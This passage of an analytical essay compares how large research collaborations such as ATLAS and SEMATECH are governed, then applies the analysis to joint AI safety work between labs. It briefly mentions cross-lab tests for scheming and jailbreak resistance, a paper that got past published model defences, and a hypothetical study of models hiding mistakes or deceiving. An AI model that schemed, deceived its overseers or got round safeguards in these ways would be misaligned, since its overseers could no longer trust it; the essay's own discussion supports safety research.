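No institute could give orders to the others. Their memorandum of understanding was not legally binding, and each institute had one vote, whatever its size. Nordberg (2022), in *How do Large Collaborations Work?*, compares the arrangement to a potluck party. Each institute promised to supply certain parts, and the collaboration collected a "tax" to buy whatever nobody had offered. It had no central cash reserve. The members elected the managers, who, according to Nordberg, "can't dictate" and could only steer discussion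 towards a decision.

ATLAS came from the merger of two groups with competing plans, and the choice of technology for one part limited the choices for others. The members set up a review panel for each main part. Each panel included supporters of the rival technologies, neutral members from elsewhere in ATLAS, and sometimes outsiders. Each side published its results in advance, sent the other written questions, and answered the questions it received at the next meeting. The panel on the calorimeter, which measures particles' energy, found that the two sides' simulations rested on incompatible assumptions, so it postponed its recommendation until they had tested prototypes. Several panels took one to two years.

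In late 1994, the members agreed on provisional interfaces between the main parts so that different groups could work in parallel. They expected to revise these interfaces and soon had to, because the original magnet design, with 12 coils and an inner diameter of 10 metres, proved too expensive and risky. A working group recommended eight coils and a diameter of 9.4 metres, which left the parts inside the magnet only 90% of their planned space.

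The change affected one part after another. The inner detector's electronics no longer fitted, so a task force made room for its cables and pipes between the calorimeter and the muon spectrometer, the outermost part. The spectrometer's designers had to give up space. The rerouted cables ran close to power supplies and picked up electrical noise, so they needed shielding. The shielding put more material in the particles' path, and engineers had to limit its effect on the calorimeter's measurements.

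The members dealt with each problem by forming a group, publishing its discussions and inviting comments from everyone. Tuertscher and colleagues argue that this worked because earlier debates had taught many scientists about parts of the detector other than their own. For example, engineers planned to cool the inner detector with binary ice, which removed heat very well. Scientists working on other parts warned that it could damage their equipment, so a task force proposed evaporative cooling instead, which carried less risk of water leaks.

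In 1993, the ATLAS panel on the muon spectrometer asked few searching questions and recommended a technology without much explanation. The losing groups protested, and the collaboration rejected the recommendation. Closer examination showed that the technology was slightly better on paper, but that the panel had overlooked manufacturing and installation problems that supporters of the rival designs knew about. The panel then had to organise more workshops and make a new recommendation. A manager with full authority could have saved that time by imposing the first choice, but might have committed ATLAS to a design that was hard to build.

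Tuertscher and colleagues also searched 2,419 technical documents for words such as "because" and "therefore", as a rough measure of how much each group justified its choices. They also mapped the overlap between fields of expertise. The calorimeter group scored higher than the muon group on both measures early on, but the muon group largely caught up after the protest. This fits their explanation, but two groups are too few to show that debate created the overlap. People who already knew several fields may have had more to debate.

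They give two reasons why central decisions would have been impractical at ATLAS. The first is a cooperation problem, since a group whose technology was rejected could leave with its staff and money. The second is a coordination problem, because nobody knew enough about all the parts to choose well among them. This second problem would arise even among completely honest partners, and it contradicts the assumption that harder coordination calls for more hierarchy.

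However, ATLAS did have some hierarchy. CERN ran the site and the accelerator, and the experiments also report to several CERN committees, according to *Governance of LHC collaborations* (Wells, 2022). U.S. ATLAS, the American part of the collaboration, had a project manager at Brookhaven National Laboratory who answered to the laboratory and to two federal funding agencies. Managers could therefore give orders within parts of the project, although nobody had authority over all of it.

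The institutes also had unusually little to fear from sharing information, because they competed for influence and credit but did not sell rival detectors. They also needed a great deal of time to reach agreement. One senior scientist described the review process as scientifically very valuable "but also very costly". ATLAS is strong evidence that huge reciprocal projects do not always need a central commander, but partners with secrets to protect or an urgent deadline might not be able to work this way.

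### SEMATECH

In 1985, Japanese firms overtook American ones in semiconductor sales. Two years later, 14 American chip makers and the US Department of Defense created SEMATECH, a non-profit research consortium. *Between Promise and Performance* (Whetsell, Leiblein and Wagner, 2019) describes how it worked. The members accounted for about 85% of American chip-making capacity and competed fiercely with each other. Each paid 1% of its sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million, and the department added roughly $100 million a year. Members also had to send staff to a shared plant in Austin, Texas, to do "pre-competitive" research, meaning work whose results they would share before competing on products.

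Unlike ATLAS, SEMATECH had a permanent central organisation with its own site. Most of its features could have served either to coordinate the work or to protect the members from one another.

| Feature | Possible coordination reason | Possible protective reason |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory payments | They pay for equipment that everyone uses | No member can enjoy the results without contributing |
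| Staff from every member at one site | Engineers can solve problems face to face | Members can see who sends capable people |
| A common plan for making smaller circuits | Everyone works towards the same targets | Little |
| Only pre-competitive research | Little | Firms can keep product secrets at home |
| No foreign members until 1996 | Little | Results are less likely to reach Japanese rivals |

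Honest partners would miss the common plan and the face-to-face work most. The payment rule mainly prevented free-riding, in which a member leaves others to bear the cost. A firm with sales of $500 million had to pay $5 million, however useful it expected the research to be. Fully trustworthy partners could have relied on voluntary contributions, although they might still have wanted a simple formula to avoid long discussions about fairness.

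A central body also reduced the number of negotiations, because the 14 firms needed one common agreement instead of up to 91 pairwise ones. Whetsell and colleagues argue that self-government by the members would have been too unstable and leadership by a single organisation too inflexible. The firms would also have had good reason to distrust a leader that competed with them. Having fewer negotiations is a coordination benefit, but the need for a neutral leader comes largely from conflicting interests.

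SEMATECH's early history suggests that fear of leaking information to rivals was a serious obstacle. Whetsell and colleagues cite earlier accounts of difficulties over secrecy and information sharing, even though the members shared a site and management. The consortium later shifted its focus from horizontal relationships, between competing chip makers, to vertical ones, between firms at different stages of production. Firms usually have less to fear from working with suppliers than with direct rivals. If coordination had been the only problem, the members would have had less reason to make this change.

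The American industry's share of the market recovered, and many scholars regard SEMATECH as a success. But Whetsell and colleagues point out that it remains unclear how SEMATECH succeeded. Many things besides joint research affect a country's market share, and no similar group of American chip makers tried to do the same work without a central organisation. SEMATECH does show that rivals can create common management and a common workplace without holding shares that pay them a profit.

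### Eighteen projects with government funding

The Advanced Technology Program (ATP) was a US government programme that paid part of the cost of risky industrial research. Dyer and Powell, in *Perspectives on the Determinants of Success in ATP-sponsored R&D Joint Ventures*, interviewed companies in 18 of its projects, all on technology that car makers might use. The programme called these projects joint ventures, but the members did not have to form a jointly owned company. Each project had 2 to 21 members and a budget of at least $5 million, about half of it from the government. Twelve were still running, and six had finished or ended early.

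The participants said that successful projects had more knowledge sharing and lower coordination costs. Dyer and Powell drew a diagram of what affected each.

| Factor | Effect through trust and information sharing | Effect through coordination costs |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier work together | Helps | None shown |
| Direct competitors in the project | Harms | None shown |
| More members | Harms | Harms |
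| Low staff turnover | Helps | None shown |
| Working close together | Helps | Helps |

In this account, the presence of competitors harms a project only by reducing trust, while size and distance both reduce trust and create coordination costs. The participants saw low trust and coordination costs as partly separate problems, which supports one of Gulati and Singh's premises. Projects with more than about eight members seemed to do worse.

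Participants also said that hiring a professional project manager was worth the high cost. This is the most direct support in these interviews for some kind of central coordination, though not for ownership. Participants also valued a strong technology leader, particularly one that was a likely customer for the result. The government's project managers seem to have played little part in running the projects.

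Planning also helped. Companies had to describe their project in detail to win funding, and one participant said that writing the proposal "would be valuable" even if they did nothing else. The companies thought this planning made the later work run more smoothly, though their firmer commitments also made it harder to change course. That is a disadvantage in research where partners learn what they need from each other as they go.

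Dyer and Powell call their conclusions suggestive. Members of the same project sometimes disagreed sharply about whether it had succeeded, and people who think a project failed may remember its meetings as worse than they were. The interviews are still useful because they cover disappointing projects, which the better-known cases leave out.

### Technical standards inside one firm

In all these projects, separate organisations had to agree on technical standards. In *Technology strategy, governance structure and interdivisional coordination*, Argyres (1995) studied the same problem inside two large companies, IBM and General Motors, whose divisions depended on one another's technology. Argyres concluded that a centralised structure makes it easier for divisions to agree on standards when the potential gains from agreement are large. But central control distorts division managers' incentives,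 and headquarters finds it harder to judge each division by its own results.

This seems to conflict with the B-2 study, in which shared standards reduced the need for authority. Both findings can be true if authority is most useful for choosing a standard, especially when firms have already invested in different systems, and less useful once one is chosen.

The comparison of IBM and General Motors does not show that central authority has to come from ownership, or that honest partners would need it. The centralised structure Argyres describes also came with weaker rewards for each division's own performance. In Alonso and colleagues' model, such a change makes managers report more truthfully and compromise more readily, even if they keep the right to decide for themselves. Some of the apparent benefit of central authority may therefore come from the change in incentives.

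### What the cases have in common

| Case | Interdependence | Interfaces | Authority | Ownership | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-2 | Strongly reciprocal | Changed greatly in 1983, then more stable | Lead contractor and government customer | Separate companies under contract | A working aircraft, 18 months late |
| ATLAS | Strongly reciprocal | Provisional, with repeated changes | Elected managers who could not give orders | Independent institutes that supplied parts | A working detector, after long debate and some redesign |
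| SEMATECH | Reciprocal at the common site, pooled elsewhere | Common targets for the technology | Separate central organisation | Non-profit consortium | Industry recovered, but the cause is uncertain |
| ATP projects | Varied | Planned in the funding proposal | Often a hired project manager | Separate companies | Mixed |
| IBM and General Motors | Divisions shared technology | Standards that divisions had to agree on | Company headquarters | One owner in each company | Central control made agreement easier |

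The B-2 and ATLAS are the most informative pair because both involved strongly reciprocal work and unstable interfaces. The B-2 had a lead contractor and a powerful customer, while ATLAS relied on debate and votes, so interdependence alone does not determine how much authority partners need. The B-2's partners agreed on a major redesign in seven months, whereas some ATLAS panels took up to two years to choose a single technology. Authority may explain only part of this difference, because the B-2 companies had already settled on one basic design and ATLAS began with several.

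Northrop and its partners used a shared database, and ATLAS used published documents and simulations, to let everyone in each project see the current design and the reasons for changes to it, so fewer questions needed a decision from above. Such openness would be harder to arrange between companies that must keep much of their technology secret.

### Why famous successes can mislead

Researchers tend to study projects that produced something remarkable, and partnerships that collapse in their first year leave few documents. Suppose a researcher finds 80 successful joint projects, 60 with a central authority and 20 without. The invented figures below show two histories that would each produce those successes.

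| | Started with central authority | Succeeded | Started without it | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority triples the success rate | 100 | 60 | 100 | 20 |
| Authority makes no difference | 150 | 60 | 50 | 20 |

In the first history, 60% of the projects with a central authority succeed, compared with 20% of those without one. In the second, 40% of each group succeed. A researcher who studies only the successful projects, however carefully, cannot tell the two histories apart.

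ATLAS shows that tightly coupled work can succeed without anyone having the power to command, and the B-2 shows that it can succeed without common ownership. Neither case shows how often other partners would succeed in the same way, or whether a different structure would have worked better.

The ATP interviews suffer less from this problem, but they cover only projects that had won government funding and lasted at least a year. In all four joint projects, public funders (the Air Force, the Department of Defense, the ATP and the agencies behind ATLAS) also paid much of the cost and could ask for plans and reports in return. Such a funder gives partners a reason to settle their disagreements even if it never issues an order. Two private companies that finance their own joint research would not have that pressure, so these cases may understate how much authority such companies would need to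 create for themselves.

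## Cross-lab AI safety research as a test case

Leading AI companies have cooperated on safety for several years, mostly by comparing results or exchanging information, and have seldom had to adjust their daily work to one another. Their experience shows how little authority such loosely coupled work needs, but it is a poor guide to tightly coupled research. A hypothetical project is more useful for examining that kind of work.

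### What AI companies have done together

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on models that the other had already released (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and compared them with four of its own models. Both companies relaxed some of their own models' safeguards for the tests. Among other things, OpenAI tested whether a model keeps a password secret, invents facts or schemes against its instructions. According to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025), none of the models appeared seriously misaligned, though some were too willing to help with misuse.

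Each company needed a finished model from the other, so the work was sequential in both directions. The companies tested released models and did not retrain them between rounds, so the work did not become reciprocal. Each company chose its own tests and judged the results. Neither could direct the other's researchers or require changes to the other's model.

Even this simple exchange had some coordination costs. OpenAI left out one group of tests because the two companies structure developers' instructions to a model differently. Some of its test conversations came from people who had looked for weaknesses in OpenAI's own models, so the comparison was not like for like. In one test of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), the Claude models looked worse than OpenAI's o3 until researchers allowed for the automatic grader's mistakes. OpenAI nevertheless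 found the tests fairly easy to run. It thought common testing software and more standardisation would make the next round easier, and it did not suggest common management.

Researchers from competing companies also write papers together. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper whose authors included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, urged developers to preserve their ability to monitor the reasoning models write out before answering. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), researchers from these three companies and elsewhere attacked 12 published defences for language models and got past most of them more than 90% of the time. Co-authors adjust to one another, since a change in one part of a paper may require changes elsewhere. But a draft is easy to share, and anyone who disagrees strongly can withdraw. Neither paper required one company to direct another's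 staff.

The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that AI companies set up in 2023, is more permanent. *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026) lists six members (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic) and more than $10 million in funding for security research and evaluations. An executive director leads the Forum, and a board of representatives from its members oversees it, according to the Forum's *Our mission*.

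Since March 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum have had an agreement to tell each other about weaknesses in their models, attempts to steal or manipulate the models, and dangerous abilities. The Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks, security flaws and improved safety procedures. The Forum has also used the agreement to develop datasets for testing how models respond to requests that could serve good or harmful ends.

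This is mainly pooled interdependence, because one company can act on another's warning without either of them changing how it does research. The director can organise the Forum's own projects but has no authority over a member's researchers or models. Members share information voluntarily, and their own representatives make up the board.

### The planned standards body

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for an American organisation to test the most powerful AI systems before release. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported in September that the three companies were already discussing such a body when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly called for coordination on testing and auditing.

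By late September, the plan was provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that the companies hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. They had modelled it on FINRA, the organisation through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves. They had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order did not win enough support within the Trump administration, so they went ahead without it. The authority would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors. The companies had not specified its enforcement powers.

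The working group had also not settled who could join or whether the authority would run tests itself, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese-language account of the same plan. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some of this testing, but some of the group doubted that the center had enough resources.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed a separate safety accord with the White House on 29 September, Faisal (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*. In early December they agreed to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month. Stan (2026) adds in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that they set January dates for control standards and board reviews. The accord is nonbinding, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force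 Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). Three bills in Congress would go further. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in *The strongest AI bills yet*.

A standards body makes rules for its members and is not a research alliance. It might require a company to test a model for deception before release, and a strong one might penalise a company that refused. But its staff would not tell two companies' researchers which experiment to run next. If such a body gained real power over its members, that would be evidence about how rivals enforce common rules, but it would not show that joint research needs hierarchy.

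The authority could still reduce the coordination costs of joint research, without putting anyone in charge of it, by standardising how companies run and report tests.

| Activity | Interdependence | Who decides | Authority over another company's staff or models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 tests of each other's models | Sequential in both directions | Each company chose its own tests | None |
| Papers written across companies | Reciprocal, on a small scale | The authors | None |
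| Frontier Model Forum's exchange of information | Mainly pooled | Each member chooses what to share | None |
| Planned standards authority | Not joint research | A working group, until the launch | Not yet decided |

### Arguments for and against a joint laboratory

These activities involve little tightly coupled work, so they cannot show whether such work would need a joint laboratory. The public arguments about cooperation between AI companies do not settle this either, because they are mostly based on other considerations.

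According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), Hassabis argued that a testing organisation would need substantial funding, mostly from industry, to attract leading technical staff and pay for large-scale tests. This is an argument for pooling money and equipment, and it would apply even if each test were a separate task that required no contact between companies.

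Meserole, the Forum's executive director, warned against setting up new institutions where existing channels would do, because building on trusted relationships is faster. This is a kind of coordination argument against a new joint organisation. But Meserole was discussing how companies and governments share information about threats, which is far less demanding than running experiments together.

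*The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, an online comment, suggests that the Forum could provide private channels through which companies might share safety research that they would not publish because of commercial risk. The suggestion is therefore more about protection than coordination.

Lewis Ho and colleagues came closer to proposing a joint laboratory in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023). One of their four models was an international AI Safety Project that would bring together leading researchers and engineers. But they were designing public institutions and did not try to determine when two companies' tasks become so closely linked that they need a common manager.

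None of these proposals rests on Gulati and Singh's argument. Applying it to AI safety research, as the hypothetical project below does, is therefore an inference from other industries.

### Secrecy, rivalry and competition law

Some obstacles other than coordination costs would also affect the form of joint safety research. For example, companies may not want to reveal unreleased models or training methods. A separate, jointly owned company could hold the shared material and keep its staff away from the parents' other projects. If two labs formed such a company to protect that information, their choice would support the transaction cost account.

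Partners who trust each other may still want secrecy. They may fear that someone will steal a shared model, or that a published method for finding dangerous behaviour will help people produce it. Both partners would then want strong security at a shared site. Those controls might look like hierarchy, but they would not help the researchers coordinate their work.

Rivalry can also interrupt a project that is technically simple. Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* reports that a dispute over terms of use led Anthropic to withdraw OpenAI's special access to its models shortly after the 2025 tests. A joint director would have needed control over access to Anthropic's models to prevent this. Companies outside a collaboration may object too. The Straits Times reports that Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American labs of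 forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety.

Competition law is a separate issue because it applies however much the partners trust each other. In September 2026, OpenAI's global policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company saw no need for a waiver to coordinate on safety with Anthropic and Google. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) also describes a bill by Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff that would give AI companies a narrow exemption to share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. Meserole asked for clearer guidance on what companies may share. Lawyers might prefer a contract or a separate company, but neither would change how many technical decisions the researchers have to make together.

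### One project in three versions

Suppose two AI labs want to know whether rewarding a model for admitting its mistakes makes it more honest, or only better at hiding them. The labs trust each other completely, the law allows them to cooperate, and both want only the right answer. They could organise the project in three ways.

| Version | Decisions that have to fit together | Cheapest adequate mechanism | Signs that it is failing |
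|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled: each lab publishes its results on a common test | Questions, settings, grading and treatment of refusals | A published standard | The labs get different scores for the same model, or keep asking for exceptions |
| Sequential: lab 1 trains a model and lab 2 examines it | Delivery date, form of access, safeguards to switch off, and how long the model stays unchanged | A contract with a schedule and a contact person at each lab | Examiners wait with nothing to do, or lab 1 has to deliver the same model repeatedly |
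| Reciprocal: the labs change training and measurement every week on one shared model | Which change comes next, which copy is current, who uses the computers, and when to return to an earlier copy | Two project leads in daily contact under a contract, a joint committee for disputes and the budget, and a single director if disputes are common | Decisions take longer than a week, or nobody can tell what caused a result |

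#### A common test

In the pooled version, each lab trains its own model, asks it the same 500 questions and publishes the results. The labs hardly need to talk once the test has begun, but they have to define their terms carefully beforehand. The invented results below show why.

| | Refused | Right | Wrong | Wrong, out of all questions | Wrong, out of questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
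| Lab 1's model | 350 | 50 | 100 | 20% | 67% |
| Lab 2's model | 50 | 300 | 150 | 30% | 33% |

Lab 1's model does better if the labs measure errors as a share of all questions, and much worse if they count only the questions it answered. Real models also differ in how often they refuse to answer. In the 2025 exercise, OpenAI found that the Claude models refused up to 70% of the questions in its hallucination tests, while o3 and o4-mini refused fewer and made more errors.

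A written standard solves this problem completely, as long as someone keeps it up to date. A joint committee would have almost nothing to do between editions, and a director would have no one to manage.

The labs can check the standard by running the test on the same third model. If that model gets about 20% of the 500 questions wrong, chance alone should rarely put the labs' scores more than five percentage points apart. A larger gap would suggest that they are running or grading the test differently. Better instructions would probably fix that without changing who has authority.

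#### One lab trains and the other examines

In the sequential version, lab 1 trains two copies of a model, one with the new rewards and one without. Lab 2 examines both without knowing which is which. The labs have to agree that neither copy will change during the examination. Otherwise, lab 2 could get half its results from one version of a copy and half from another.

The main danger is that the models arrive late. If lab 2 sets aside ten people and the models are two weeks late, it could lose 20 person-weeks of work. A director with power over both labs could demand earlier delivery but might not be able to make the training finish sooner. An easier precaution is to have another model or other work ready for the examiners.

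A contract can set the dates and describe the technical interface, including the format of instructions, which caused difficulty in 2025. Each lab also needs a contact person who can answer questions quickly. If most of lab 2's questions are about how to operate the models, the interface description is inadequate and the labs should improve it.

The problem is more serious if lab 2's findings keep leading lab 1 to retrain the model before lab 2 has finished examining it. Work then flows in both directions, so the labs are running a reciprocal project under a contract designed for a sequential one. They need either a faster way to decide on changes or an agreement to save all changes for the next round.

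#### One shared model that changes every week

In the reciprocal version, lab 1 adjusts the training and lab 2 adjusts the measurements, each in response to the previous week's results. Suppose the first test finds deception in 20% of conversations, both labs make a change, and the next test finds it in 12%. The labs can't yet tell whether the new training reduced deception, because they haven't tested the old training with the new measurements or the new training with the old measurements.

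| | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| Old training | 20% | 8% |
| New training | 30% | 12% |

The new training has increased deception by half, whichever test the labs use. The rate seemed to fall only because the new test misses more deception. Both labs were honest and competent, and each of their changes may have been sensible on its own.

The labs can prevent this mistake without a manager. They can let only one lab make a change each week, so they will know which change caused the result, but they will work at half the pace. Or they can run both tests on every new model, which keeps the pace but needs more computing time. The best choice may vary from week to week and depends on information from both labs.

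Suppose the labs face about 100 such choices a year. Their two project leads settle most of them by talking, and the rest go to a joint committee that meets every ten working days. A disputed choice then waits five working days on average. If each day of waiting wastes $20,000 of staff and computing time, a director who decides within one day would save four days, or $80,000, per dispute. If the director and a small staff cost $1.2 million a year, the savings would cover that cost only if at least 15 choices a year were disputed.

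Whether they reach that number depends on the two leads. If the leads can settle 90 of the 100 choices, only ten go to the committee, and a director would cost more than the delays. If they can settle only 80, a director is worth having. The committee could also meet weekly to cut the average wait to 2.5 days. A director would then save only $30,000 per dispute, and the labs would need 40 disputes to justify the appointment.

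Gulati and Singh's argument needs an extra step here. Closer coupling creates more joint choices, but honest researchers can settle many of these themselves. The case for authority depends on how many choices remain unsettled after they have talked, and on how much harm a delay would do. The labs might also take turns making the final decision, which would take almost no effort. That would end every deadlock, though the project could lose direction if each lab used its turn to pursue a different idea.

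The labs could also appoint a director without forming a jointly owned company, by naming one in a contract and lending staff to the project full-time. But the staff would still depend on their own labs for promotion, as in Srikanth and Puranam's software projects. The labs could reduce this problem by letting the director write the staff's performance reviews. A joint company would become attractive if the director often had to move people between tasks and the labs, though willing to help, could not release them quickly enough.

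A company would also take longer to set up than a contract. Suppose the labs need an answer within two years, and can agree on a contract in two months but need nine to create a company. That would leave 22 months for research under the contract but only 15 under the company. The company's researchers would have to work about 47% faster to get as much done by the deadline.

### How the balance might change in practice

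The invented figures for the reciprocal project could change considerably with the pace of AI development, the available equipment and researchers' tools.

Quick decisions are more valuable when models change rapidly. By the time OpenAI published its 2025 results in late August, it had already launched GPT-5, the successor to the models in the exercise. A safety project that waits a month for a decision may produce good results about a model that few people still use.

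But rapid change also makes a distant centre less useful, because its information goes out of date. If conditions change ten times as fast as in the earlier example of Moeller and Krishnamachari's rule, two strongly coupled labs should wait for a full picture only if it is less than about five and a half days old. A board that meets monthly would therefore be poorly suited to making weekly research decisions. A director who works alongside the researchers would do better, and so might the researchers if they all received the same daily report.

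Unstable interfaces also strengthen the case for some authority. The scientists at ATLAS dealt with them without a commander, but this took a long time, and the delay could be a more serious disadvantage for an AI lab than it was for particle physicists.

Scarce computing power is perhaps the strongest coordination reason for a single director. If the labs' experiments were independent, each lab could use the shared machines for half the week. But in the reciprocal version, lab 2 cannot run its tests until lab 1 has finished training the current model, and an extra test of one result may delay the next training run. Whoever sets the timetable therefore influences the direction of the research. Two leads can share this job while the machines have time for nearly everything they want to run. When they have to reject many useful experiments, they need a common set of priorities, and they may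 find it easier to let one person apply them.

The labs could share the machines without owning them jointly. One lab could lend them to the project, or both could rent them from a supplier and give the director control of the timetable. Shared ownership might help if no supplier offered a long enough lease, but the problem then would be obtaining equipment, not coordinating researchers.

#### AI tools and the number of decisions

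AI tools may reduce the need for hierarchy by making it easier for labs to communicate. A model could read one lab's experiment records, summarise the changes, convert test results between formats and answer the other lab's questions at any hour. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes Petri, an open-source tool in which AI agents create test environments for other models. If both labs use a tool like this, they share some of the procedures that a manager might otherwise have to impose.

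The same tools let researchers run more experiments, which creates more decisions. Suppose better communication cuts the share of decisions that the two leads cannot settle from 20% to 10%, but the labs now make 200 decisions a year instead of 100. They would still have 20 disputes a year. AI tools would make the project more productive, but a director would be no less useful.

Tools can also introduce mistakes, as the automatic grader did in 2025. If both labs rely on the same faulty grader, they will agree on wrong results. They should therefore have people check a sample of the results, especially those that would change the next week's training.

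#### Different approaches and slow beginnings

A joint laboratory might also reduce the variety of the labs' research. Some of Anthropic's tests in 2025 covered subjects that OpenAI had given less priority, including whistleblowing and bizarre behaviour. OpenAI thought these tests were valuable because they examined its models in less familiar situations. A joint team that had to agree on a single list of tests might have left them out. The alliance simulations showed a similar trade-off between coordination and exploration, although the loss of exploration was often small.

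The labs can limit this loss by joining only the reciprocal part of the work. They might share one model and one weekly timetable but continue to develop new tests separately. Researchers outside the joint team would still be free to question its methods, and the director would have fewer people to manage.

The Frontier Model Forum's experience suggests that even a loose arrangement can be slow to set up. According to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the Forum's staff worked with its members' experts and lawyers during the year before the March 2025 agreement to define what the companies would share. Some of that time probably went on secrecy and competition law, so it does not measure coordination costs alone. But a joint company would raise those legal questions too, along with questions about capital, staff and control.

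This favours starting with an arrangement that the labs can change. They could sign a six-month contract for the reciprocal project and record every decision that needed both sides, how long it was delayed and what harm the delay did. If the two leads settled nearly everything, the labs would not need to add authority for the sake of coordination. If harmful disputes kept arising, they could appoint a director. They should consider a joint company only if the director's decisions were sound but the labs repeatedly failed to carry them out because the staff had different employers.
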